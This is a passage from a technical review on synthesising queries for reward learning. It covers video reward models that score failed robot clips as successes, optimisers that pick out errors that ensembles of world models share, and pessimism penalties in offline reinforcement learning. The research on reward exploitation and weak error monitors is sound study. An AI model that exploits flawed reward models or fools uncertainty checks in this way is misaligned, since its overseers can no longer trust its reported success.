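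Choosing trajectories by predicted reward adds the selection effect. Kong and colleagues used their reward model to replace an existing robot trajectory whenever it scored one of four alternatives higher. Of the 310 replacements, 219 turned out worse when executed. The average quality of the selected trajectories still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the total gains outweighed the losses. Policies trained on these trajectories succeeded 74.2% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the original set and 76.3% when a second model, trained to recognise overestimates, could block replacements. These policies learned from real executions of the chosen actions, so false rewards could affect only which trajectories were chosen, a protection that policies trained directly on imagined rewards lack.

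### Reward models that pay for bad videos

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator itself to earn higher rewards, instead of searching for a query inside a fixed world model. Two general-purpose video reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, gave high scores to four kinds of bad video. In some, blur or an obstruction hid a defect. Others showed hardly any movement, simplified the background to avoid mistakes, or broke physical laws while appearing to satisfy the instruction. The rewards did not climb much during this training, so the examples are clearer evidence of weaknesses in the reward models than of an optimiser exploiting them.

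The researchers then assembled 60 clips in which the robot failed or the outcome was impossible to verify. Both reward models gave every clip a positive reward, but they produce graded quality scores, so a positive score need not mean that the task succeeded. A more informative test used two large multimodal models that received the instruction and explicit scoring criteria. They still rewarded 50 and 57 of the 60 clips.

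Li and colleagues replaced direct scoring with a longer procedure. A model first describes the clip without knowing the task, which makes it less likely to report the desired behaviour instead of what it sees. It separately lists what the task requires, compares the two, re-examines doubtful frames and uses a program that tracks moving points. A fixed rule then sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows a failure or is inconclusive. With this procedure, one model rewarded none of the 60 clips and the other rewarded 3. Without the final rule, they rewarded 48 and 51, so most of the improvement came from that rule. However, automatic labels defined the failures, and the researchers had refined the procedure on the same clips, so its error rate on new videos could be higher.

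*VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives. Such a threshold cannot help with the milk carton, because the video does show a success.

### Paying less for a doubtful success

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the imagined reward but reduce it when the video looks unreliable. Their world model generates eight frames at a time from the robot's planned actions. A separate network estimates a hallucination score H between 0 and 1 for each group of frames, and the reward R becomes

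R̂ = (1 − αH) R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the scoring network, they generated video for recorded actions and compared it with what had really happened. The target score combines the similarity of image features, the consistency of depth, the consistency of motion, and image quality. Once trained, the network needs no real frames for comparison.

At the paper's usual setting, α = 0.3, a success with the worst possible hallucination score still earns 70% of the full reward, while a failure in believable video earns nothing. The policy can therefore still learn from false successes when all its other attempts fail. The hallucination penalty has more effect when several attempts appear to succeed. Training reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so among apparent successes it favours those with more believable video.

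On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% before training to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the same system without the hallucination score. Adding the score raised success by 8 points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, where a stronger penalty of α = 1 worked better. On a real robot, success rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

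People also labelled 50 generated clips, 18 of which they considered hallucinated. Given a hallucinated clip and one that wasn't, the network gave the hallucinated one the higher score 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better. In query synthesis, a similar score could reduce the weight of a rater's label on a doubtful query, but Chen and colleagues applied theirs only to automatic rewards.

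### Imagined success and actual success

The simplest way to test an imagined reward is to run the same policy in the world model and in the real environment, then compare the success rates. Liu and colleagues did this for two bowl-placing tasks, first with the bowl in positions like those in the world model's training data and then in new positions. Each rate comes from 25 attempts. The improved world model was trained further to make its rollouts resemble recorded ones.

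| Task and bowl position | Success in the simulator | Imagined, ordinary world model | Imagined, improved world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, new | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, new | 68% | 88% | 76% |

In the new positions of the first task, the policy never succeeded, but the ordinary world model and the success classifier together scored 9 of 25 attempts as successes. The classifier had labelled about 11% of failures as successes on the simulator's own videos, which would explain about 3 of the 9. The rest must come from videos of successes that did not happen or from frames that caused classifier errors. In a wider comparison, Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary world model overestimated weak policies most, which makes them look closer to good policies than they are.

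Other comparisons are more encouraging. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), a person judged 600 pairs of real and imagined robot attempts by the same criteria. The success rates differed by 12 percentage points on average, and policies that did better in reality generally did better in imagination (a correlation of 0.86). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six robot policies, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. In *Rollback* (2026), a reward model classed none of 40 imagined replays of eight failed real attempts as successes, though the world model had trained on those attempts.

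These results are encouraging for ranking existing policies, but they are weaker evidence about the accuracy of labels for individual queries. An average success rate can be right even if the world model turns some failures into successes and as many successes into failures, whereas a reward model learns from each label separately. The policies in these comparisons also hadn't been optimised against the world model used to evaluate them.

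Optimising against a learned model does not always open a gap between predicted and actual returns. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner adjusts its actions by gradient steps in a learned model, and its predicted and actual returns stayed close on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. This is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, whereas a synthesised query has to stay believable over a whole clip. In *Dream to Remember*, however, one world model was considered too inaccurate for optimising a policy, so no reward model was trained for it, and its practice rollouts ran for a fixed length instead of stopping at a predicted success.

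## Can disagreement between models give warning of a bad query?

A single world model's output looks the same whether it is a guess or a well-founded prediction. Comparing several separately trained models can help to tell the two apart, because their guesses tend to differ. Disagreement is a useful warning where data are missing, but it does not reveal mistakes that all the models share, and an optimiser that avoids disagreement tends to select those mistakes. ReQueST has only one world model, so a designer would have to add this check.

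### Training several world models

The usual method is a probabilistic ensemble, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used for planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They trained five neural networks on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Each network's training set is N random draws, with replacement, from the N recorded transitions, so it contains some transitions several times and omits about 37% of them. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but diverge where data are sparse, because there a network's prediction depends on which transitions it happened to receive.

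Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. If a single number s′ describes that state, training minimises the sum over all transitions of

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

The first term penalizes an error heavily when the network has predicted a small variance. The second stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. If the average squared error in some situation is 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4.

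Three measures of uncertainty are common. For m networks with means μ₁ to μₘ and an overall mean μ̄, they are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Spread of the means | √[(1/m) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²] |
| Largest pairwise distance | the largest value of \|μᵢ − μⱼ\| |
| Largest predicted variance | the largest value of σᵢ² |

The first two measure ignorance, which more data would reduce, while the third is meant to measure randomness in the environment, which would remain however much data was collected. Suppose the next state is the roll of a fair die and all five networks have learned its distribution perfectly. Each predicts a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.9, so the spread of the means is zero but the predicted variance is large. A rule against high predicted variance would exclude any query that includes such a roll, or one in which another driver might turn either way, even though both are possible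 and the model predicts them correctly.

Predicted variance is not a reliable sign of ignorance either. Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. It can also fail because of how the network was trained. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the published code of a world model for a four-legged robot. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared error. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average penalty is (s′ − μ)² + σ², which is always lowest when σ is zero. Training had shrunk the predicted standard deviation to less than 1/1,800 of the model's actual error.

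Video generators that produce a different future on each run need a separate test of whether their randomness is realistic. *CaliBench* (2026) compares generated videos of dice, cards and falling balls with the known odds, using 32 videos for each case.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose a car hits a solid barrier and moves 0 metres further. Three world models predict how far it goes after impact, with negative numbers for bouncing back. In one case, the recordings contain no barriers of this kind, and the models' predictions differ widely. In the other, the recordings contain many cars passing through open gates that look like the barrier, and all three models predict that the car will drive through.

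| | Predictions (metres) | Mean | Spread of the means | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | −3, 0.5, 4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Shared mistake | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

The shared mistake has four times the error but about a thirty-fifth of the spread. An identity explains how this can happen. For any set of predictions and any true value y,

average of (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

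The left side is the models' average squared error. The last term is the square of their spread, which we can compute without knowing the truth. The middle term is the error the models have in common, which we can't determine from their predictions. The spread accounts for 8.2 of the total 8.4 when data are missing, but only 0.007 of 4.007 when the models share a mistake. Adding a hundred more models trained in the same way would make the estimate of 2.0 more precise but would not change the shared error.

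Models can share mistakes because they learn from the same recordings, have the same architecture, or use the same encoder. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder and decoder that redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data, while keeping the agent and the goal in the right places. If several world models used that encoder, they would all start from the wrong walls and could agree on a route that passes through a real wall.

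In the robot ensemble that Singh examined, each member shared 89% of its parameters with all the others, because five small output networks took their input from one common network. Singh also trained models that shared only their data and design. Their ratio of error to spread after 100 steps was about half as large, but their error still exceeded what the spread implied.

### What an optimiser does with a disagreement score

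A simple way to use disagreement is to subtract it from the score that the optimiser maximises. Suppose the score in the barrier example is the predicted distance beyond the barrier. Subtracting the spread gives 0.5 − 2.9 = −2.4 for the scattered case and 2.0 − 0.08 = 1.92 for the shared mistake. A correctly predicted trajectory that stops at the barrier scores 0, so it now ranks above the false trajectory in the scattered case, but the shared mistake still ranks first.

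The same selection happens in a large search. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good candidates, ten had poorly predicted returns, and one of those ten won 99.8% of the time. Suppose disagreement identifies nine of the ten and the optimiser discards them. If the remaining candidate's error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it, it still wins about 46% of the time, even though it is only one of 991 candidates. Catching 90% of the bad candidates therefore only roughly halves the rate at which a bad one wins.

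If the disagreement score is differentiable, a gradient-based optimiser can go beyond choosing among existing candidates and adjust the actions until the models agree, whether or not their predictions become more accurate. This argument is based on the form of the objective. Testing it would require optimising actions to reduce the disagreement score, then comparing the models' predictions with real outcomes.

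### Reward models should disagree, but world models should not

Query synthesis faces a difficulty that ordinary planning does not. Its uncertainty function Jᵤ favours disagreement among the reward models, but to keep the trajectory believable, the designer wants the world models to agree. The combined objective is

Jᵤ(τ) − β U(τ)

where U is the disagreement among the world models and β is its weight. Both terms tend to rise in unfamiliar places, so raising one and lowering the other can be hard. Here are three candidate queries with invented values:

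| What the query shows | Reward models' disagreement | World models' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary road | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A gravel track, recorded but never labelled | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ground that no recording covers | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When β is below about 0.43, the optimiser chooses the unrecorded ground, where the label would be informative if the picture could be trusted. When β is above 5, it chooses the ordinary road, where the label would give the reward models little new information. Between these values, it chooses the gravel track, which is the best query of the three.

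Now suppose raters have labelled the gravel track and the reward models' disagreement there has fallen to 0.1. The optimiser chooses the unrecorded ground if β is below 1 and the ordinary road if β is above 1. No query that is both informative and trustworthy is left, so no value of β can produce one. Labelling therefore tends to narrow the useful range for β. New recordings could widen it, but someone would have to act in the real environment to make them.

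The conflict also affects the rater's decision to stop. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a rater can judge progress by whether the queries chosen for uncertainty are truly ambiguous or just easy questions that confuse the reward models. But a broken simulation can also produce an ambiguous picture, so the rater might stop because the world model has failed rather than because the reward models have learned enough. Their experiments used only one world model, so they could not measure how often the two kinds of disagreement rise together.

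### How well does disagreement track error?

Researchers usually answer this with the rank correlation between disagreement and error. It is 1 if sorting predictions by either one gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated robots, a runner and a hopper, and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the models predicted recorded transitions from other policies. For the second, the researchers trained policies inside the learned model and selected the five whose returns it overestimated most. They then loaded the imagined states and actions into the true simulator to see what would have happened next.

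| Measure | Running robot, other recordings | Running robot, exploiting policies | Hopping robot, other recordings | Hopping robot, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the spread of the means with the average predicted variance, did slightly better than the other measures. For the running robot, however, all three became much less reliable on the exploiting policies, the ones most like synthesised queries. Those policies were also trained without any penalty for disagreement, so training did not push them towards errors the models share. The measures might be even less reliable on policies trained with such a penalty. Predicted variance did well partly because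 the simulated robots move without randomness, so a measure that confuses randomness with gaps in what the models have learned would not score worse in this test.

Lu and colleagues also found that disagreement was better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting distance from the recorded data. The models could agree on correct predictions for states far from anything recorded. This is encouraging for query synthesis, which needs unfamiliar states with accurate predictions. But finding the 1% of steps with the largest errors was harder. The average precision was about 0.25, so most alarms at a typical setting would be false.

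Disagreement within Singh's robot ensemble ranked errors even better, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, although the ensemble's training data may have included the test episodes. But the disagreement was much too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of the errors would lie within it, but after 100 steps only 4.6% did. One reason is that the published code feeds the average prediction back to every member, so differences between their predictions don't build up from step to step. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised that share to 33%.

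The shortfall also grows with rollout length. To cover 68% of the errors, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A value of β that suits short clips would therefore be much too lenient for long ones. Disagreement can help choose the less doubtful of two clips of equal length, but it can't show that either is accurate enough to label.

### Unfamiliar actions and familiar pictures

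Results are less consistent for world models that predict compressed images. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the predictions of five models of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a policy trained on the task chose the actions, but 0.03, no better than chance, when the actions were random. ReQueST deliberately does not penalise unusual actions, so its queries may look more like the random actions.

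In two other families of world model, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis tried to raise them by adding a measure of distance from the training data. The combination had helped with the original five models, but when applied to these two families without refitting, it lowered the correlations to 0.76 and 0.39.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) used three models with a shared, fixed image encoder on a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error, measured as the distance between the block's predicted and true positions, fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15, and a synthesised clip may have 50 steps.

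They then made the surface slippery. The block kept sliding and the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times. Changing only the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the models making almost no use of the block's motion. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all signs of that motion, hardly changed the predictions. The motion was the only evidence that the surface had changed, so the change did not make the three models' predictions diverge. The researchers argue that more varied starting weights would not help.

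Another of their tests is closer to query synthesis, because a query optimiser can choose unusual actions but can't make the real floor slippery. They kept the physics the same and fed the models unusual actions. By step 10 the error was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large, so it greatly understated the problem. The three models were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they imitated, so a fully trained ensemble might give different figures.

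Disagreement can also fade while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined rollouts. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. From the unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to drift towards situations common in the training data, where the models agree. These situations often had high reward, and the world model systematically overestimated rewards.

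A query with this fault might begin with a car in a strange place and end with it driving normally along a road it could not have reached. The models would disagree little at the last step, so a check has to measure disagreement at every step, including the brief moment when the rollout departed from what could really happen. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps in their own models, so whether it fades may depend on the type of model.

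In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, disagreement also rose with how far the block moved, and Hansen and Wang found that fast scenes raised all their warning signals. A penalty on raw disagreement would therefore favour clips in which little happens. Hansen and Wang correct for this by dividing each signal by the average amount of change in the scene.

### What it costs with large video models

An ensemble of five world models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model. If the five models ran one after another, the four-hour wait for queries in Kazantzidis and colleagues' experiment would become about 20 hours. Sharing most of the parameters reduces the computation, but also makes the ensemble's members more likely to share mistakes.

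Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider full ensembles impractical for video models with billions of parameters. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, they instead train a small additional network that uses the video model's internal features to estimate, for each small patch of the video, the probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. In one version, the training penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch was accurate enough and 0 if it was not. If 70% of patches of a certain kind are accurate enough, the average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, so an exaggerated estimate increases it.

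Mei and colleagues trained this system on recordings of real robot arms. On DROID, a large and varied collection, its stated confidence differed from the actual share of accurate patches by about 7 percentage points on average. The system also marked some striking errors as doubtful, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper. In 50 further recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting or gripper attachments, they report only a small loss of calibration. But the mathematical guarantee covers only data like the training data. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds the same limit in such methods generally.

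A well-calibrated system may still be unable to pick out the bad clips. If 80% of all patches are accurate, a network that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between queries. Confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.37 for the version with a fixed threshold and 0.17 for a more flexible one. On DROID the correlation was 0.15.

One can approximate an ensemble with less compute by generating several videos from the same model with different random noise and measuring how much they differ. In Mei and colleagues' comparison, this spread had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against 0.36 for their confidence network, but it required generating each video several times. Hansen and Wang used the same idea, with no extra training, in a world model with 350 million parameters and found that the spread tracked the error on 9,000 unseen video sequences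 from familiar tasks.

However, all those videos come from one set of parameters, so any systematic error in the model affects them all. The spread also includes real randomness, since a good model of a die should show different numbers on different runs. To detect errors in the encoder, Hansen and Wang also decode a predicted frame into a picture, encode it again and measure how much the result has changed. An invented object or a corrupted layout tends to change in this process.

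These measurements used simulators or recordings for comparison, and the video experiments mostly used actions that had really been carried out. None of the measurements involved raters or queries synthesised for raters. A designer could still use the scores to lower the value of doubtful rollouts, to cut them short, or to decide which clips a person should check for realism.

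## Does the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning protect the queries?

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent cannot discover errors in its world model by acting in the real environment. Researchers therefore use pessimism, which means lowering the value of states and actions the model is uncertain about, or forbidding them. Query synthesis often relies on fixed recordings too, with an optimiser that searches a model trained on them. One system, Sim-OPRL, has applied pessimism to its queries and did well in simulation. But a world model is often most uncertain about accidents, so pessimism can exclude some of the queries that query synthesis was meant to produce.

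### A penalty and a halting state

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward for each step with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the world model is about the next state, and λ sets how much that uncertainty lowers the reward. (This λ is unrelated to the realism weight in ReQueST.) The agent then trains inside the world model on the reduced reward.

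The penalty is meant to make the predicted return an underestimate. When the model predicts the wrong next state, the error is the true value of the states it predicts minus the true value of the states that would really follow. Yu and colleagues prove that these errors, discounted along the policy's rollouts in the model, sum to the total error in the predicted return. If λu is at least as large as the error at every step, the penalised return cannot exceed the true one.

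For example, suppose an action leads to a goal worth 10 with probability 0.5, and to nothing otherwise. The model estimates this probability as 0.9, so it predicts a return of 9 when the true expected return is 5. The absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 0.8. Ignoring discounting, a λ of 10 gives a penalty of 8 and a penalised return of 1, which is below the true value of 5.

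The theorem requires u to be large enough in every state, and the λ it prescribes can be severe. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. If the model's predictions overlap with the truth by 99%, the penalty is then 1.98 per step, more than the largest possible reward. In practice, MOPO uses the model's predicted variance as u, which is a heuristic, so the theorem does not cover it. The approach can still be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* (2025) applies this kind of penalty to policies for physical robots.

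*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict boundary instead of a graded penalty. It classifies a state-action pair as known if the predicted and true next-state distributions are guaranteed to differ by at most α in total variation distance. Any other pair is unknown and sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

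They prove that a policy's value in this altered model exceeds its true value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting state. R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. If R is 1 and α is 0.01, this bound, without the starting-state term, is 1.8 when γ is 0.9 and values range from −10 to 10. It rises to 198 when γ is 0.99 and values range from −100 to 100. The guarantee is therefore useful over short horizons, or where the model is extremely accurate in the known region.

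The altered model can also undervalue a good policy. The theorem allows an extra loss of up to 2R/(1 − γ) times the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy reaches an unknown pair. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 181 for a policy that reaches one after 10 steps and 1.3 for a policy that reaches one after 500. Some of this loss may be unnecessary, since a pair can count as unknown even if the model predicts it correctly, as Kidambi and colleagues point out.

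Both methods remain in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents them as ways to keep a model from predicting false high-reward transitions in unknown regions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts at the boundary with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty.

### Choosing the price of uncertainty

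The choice of λ can decide which trajectory wins. Suppose an optimiser has two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

A scores higher than B until λ reaches about 1.14, so A is chosen at λ = 1 and B at λ = 2. If the uncertainties are true limits on the errors, A is worth at least 6 and B at least 5.5, so A has the better worst case and λ = 2 is too cautious. If the errors can be twice as large as the uncertainties, A may be worth only 2, and B is the safer choice. A MOReL-style rule with an uncertainty threshold between 0.5 and 4 would exclude A whatever its predicted reward.

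The right λ therefore depends on the factor by which the uncertainty estimate understates the error, and in Singh's robot ensemble that factor grew with rollout length. Researchers often choose λ by testing policies in the real environment, which would defeat the purpose in a dangerous task. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) criticise this practice and do without an uncertainty estimate. They instead lower the estimated value of states and actions from model rollouts relative to those in the recordings.

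### Where to subtract the penalty

A query optimiser maximises an acquisition function instead of a return, so a designer has to be careful about where to subtract the uncertainty penalty. ReQueST's low-reward acquisition function favours trajectories with the lowest predicted reward. Suppose trajectory C has a predicted reward of −5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while D has −4 and 4. With λ at 1, the penalised rewards are −5.5 and −8, so a search for the lowest reward picks D, the more uncertain of the two. The search would favour MOReL's HALT state even more, because its reward is deliberately set very low.

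The remedy is to subtract the penalty from the acquisition score. The low-reward score is the negative of the predicted reward. With the penalty subtracted, C scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and D scores 4 − 4 = 0, so the search picks C.

Even with the sign right, MOPO's theorem does not guarantee that the clip a rater sees could happen. The theorem concerns what would happen if the agent acted in the real environment, whereas the rater labels an imagined clip. For an acquisition score that adds up over steps, the same argument gives only a lower bound on how informative a policy's real results would be on average.

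MOReL's known region comes closer to protecting the queries. With α at 0.01, the predicted and true distributions over 50-step trajectories overlap by at least 61%, but this figure applies to rollouts drawn at random. An optimiser that keeps only the most informative rollout can choose one from the part that does not overlap. These points follow from the mathematics, but an experiment would have to show how much they matter in practice.

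### Sim-OPRL: curious about rewards, cautious about the world

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built pessimism into the choice of queries. One of their motivating examples is intensive care, where nobody can try treatments at random but doctors can compare how two imaginary patients progress. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, starts with recorded trajectories without rewards.

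First, it trains an ensemble of five world models on the recordings. It averages their predictions to get a single model T̂, and measures uncertainty as

u_T(s, a) = R_max × the largest difference between any two models' predictions

where R_max is the highest possible total reward for a trajectory. It also keeps five reward models, R̂₁ to R̂₅, which it trains on the preferences collected so far.

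Next, it trains one policy for each reward model. Policy i maximises the expected sum, over rollouts in T̂, of

R̂ᵢ(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a)

This step is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about transitions. If one of the five reward models assigns a high reward to a treatment, its policy will use that treatment, and an expert can confirm or reject the high reward. But the policy is penalized at every step where the world models disagree about the treatment's effect.

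The algorithm then generates ten rollouts of each policy. Its query is the pair of rollouts, from different policies, on which the reward models disagree most about the winner. If one reward model gives trajectory A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 20%, the disagreement is 0.7. After the rater answers, the algorithm retrains the reward models and repeats the process. In practice it collects preferences in batches to save computation.

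When the preference budget runs out, the final policy maximises the expected sum of

R̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a)

where R̂ is the average of the reward models and u_R is the largest difference between them. The agent therefore stays cautious about both what will happen and how good it would be, whereas the queries are cautious only about what will happen.

This search is weaker than ReQueST's. It chooses from 1,000 pairs, formed from fifty rollouts of five policies, and doesn't use gradients to adjust individual actions to make a clip more informative. The penalty shapes the policies but isn't used to choose among their rollouts.

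### What the theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the best possible policy exceeds that of the learned policy by at most

H R_max C √(c₁L₁/N_o) + 2S √(c₂L₂/N_p)

The first term comes from errors in the world model and the second from errors in the reward model. H is the length of an episode, N_o is the number of recorded transitions, and N_p is the number of preferences. L₁ and L₂ are logarithms that grow with the variety of models considered and the confidence required, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

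C measures how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy does. It is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the recordings show it. If those figures are 20% and 1%, the ratio is 20. If the best policy depends on something the recordings never show, C can be infinite, which makes the guarantee empty.

S depends on how steeply preferences respond to rewards. It is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. When the difference is that large, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that an answer gives little information about the size of the difference. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for predicting how large it is.

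More preferences reduce only the second term. If the world model alone causes a loss of ε_T and the target is a total loss of ε, the number of preferences needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target of 20, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number needed. Once ε_T reaches 20, the theorem cannot guarantee meeting the target with any number of preferences.

The proof assumes that the learner's candidates include the true dynamics, the true reward and the best policy, and that the learner solves its optimisation problems exactly. It also assumes that raters answer according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. This last assumption rules out the problem with impossible queries, because a rater who sees a patient recover through a glitch still answers according to the true reward, without getting confused, overlooking the violation or marking the clip down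 for being absurd. The theorem does not limit how many queries are impossible.

### How many preferences it needed

The experiments used five simulated environments. The table gives the average number of preferences, over six runs, needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Environment | Recorded pairs, chosen at random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | Rollouts in the true environment |
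|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid of 16 squares | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze with four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | Target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis simulation has 1,440 patient states and three treatments that can each be on or off. The only rewards are +1 for survival and −1 for death. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many preferences there as the better of the two methods that ask about recorded behaviour. The last column shows a method that can act in the true environment and improve its world model as it goes, so it serves only as a benchmark. It needed fewer preferences than Sim-OPRL in the sepsis simulation, which suggests that Sim-OPRL would need far fewer with a better world model.

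The advantage was smaller in another test. When each method was limited to 30 preferences and the recordings showed a running robot moving at random, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and the uncertainty method 47, which is well within the margin of error. With better recordings, the scores were 80 and 72.

In every case, a program that used the true reward function answered the queries. The comparison also changes several things at once, since Sim-OPRL differs from the methods it was compared with both in simulating its queries and in choosing them through policies. To isolate pessimism, Pace and colleagues removed it from the rollouts and changed nothing else, and performance fell. Performance also fell when they removed pessimism from the final policy.

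This ablation covers only the star problem, which has five states, four actions and episodes of three steps. Its 40 recordings follow just two routes and leave it unclear how to reach one of the states. Without pessimism, the algorithm asks about regions where its estimates are unreliable, so the measured benefit of pessimism is fewer wasted labels. Because a program supplied the labels, the experiment does not show whether pessimism also prevents wrong labels. The benefit might be larger with human raters.

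Pessimism can lower an agent's return even when the reward is known exactly, as another small example from the paper shows. Action 1 reaches a good outcome 80% of the time and action 2 only 40% of the time. The world model estimates 50% for both, with a margin of error of 40 points for action 1 and 10 points for action 2. The worst cases are 10% and 40%, so a pessimistic agent chooses action 2 and gets half the return of action 1.

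### The accidents nobody recorded

Sim-OPRL quickly learned about the negative-reward state in the star problem by comparing a route through it with the best route. This was possible because the recordings include that state. Pessimism therefore doesn't rule out queries about dangerous states when the world model was trained on recordings of them.

Pessimism can keep a danger out of the queries when people have avoided it so well that no recording shows it. Suppose doctors never give two drugs together because the combination is lethal. The world models have no data on the combination and their predictions of its effects differ, so the penalty rises and keeps it out of the queries. An expert who could have rejected it at a glance is never asked about it.

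The best defence of pessimism is that the final agent, like the queries, avoids the combination. If both stay within situations the offline data covers well, a missing label elsewhere may never matter. Sim-OPRL strengthens this protection by also penalising uncertain rewards when it optimises the final policy.

The defence fails if the agent cannot stay in familiar territory. In Reddy and colleagues' map test, the deployed agent starts far from its training area, with a trap in its way. The dynamics in that test were written by hand. If they had been learned from the training recordings, a MOReL-style agent would have started in unknown territory, where every plan leads straight to HALT and earns the same score, so it would have had no reason to prefer the route around the trap. A query about the trap would have given the reward model the missing information, but the halting rule would have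 prevented the query too.

A soft penalty can also be too small. If the uncertainty is 4 and λ is 2, the penalty is 8, and the agent will still go to the unfamiliar region if the reward model mistakenly predicts 20 there.

How much useful feedback pessimism loses depends on whether there are warning signs before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model learned to avoid the edge without any recorded falls, because the recordings contained plenty of frames near it. A rule that stopped each clip at the edge would have kept these frames and lost only the falls, which the model had to invent. In their porcelain cup example, the only warning sign is the gripper opening. If no recording shows that, the rule would end the clip before the cup falls, and the rater would see nothing wrong.

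In these cases, a soft penalty has an advantage over a halting state. Yu and colleagues point out that it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Similarly, a query could include a few doubtful steps if its label is valuable enough, while a halting rule forbids them regardless of the label's value.

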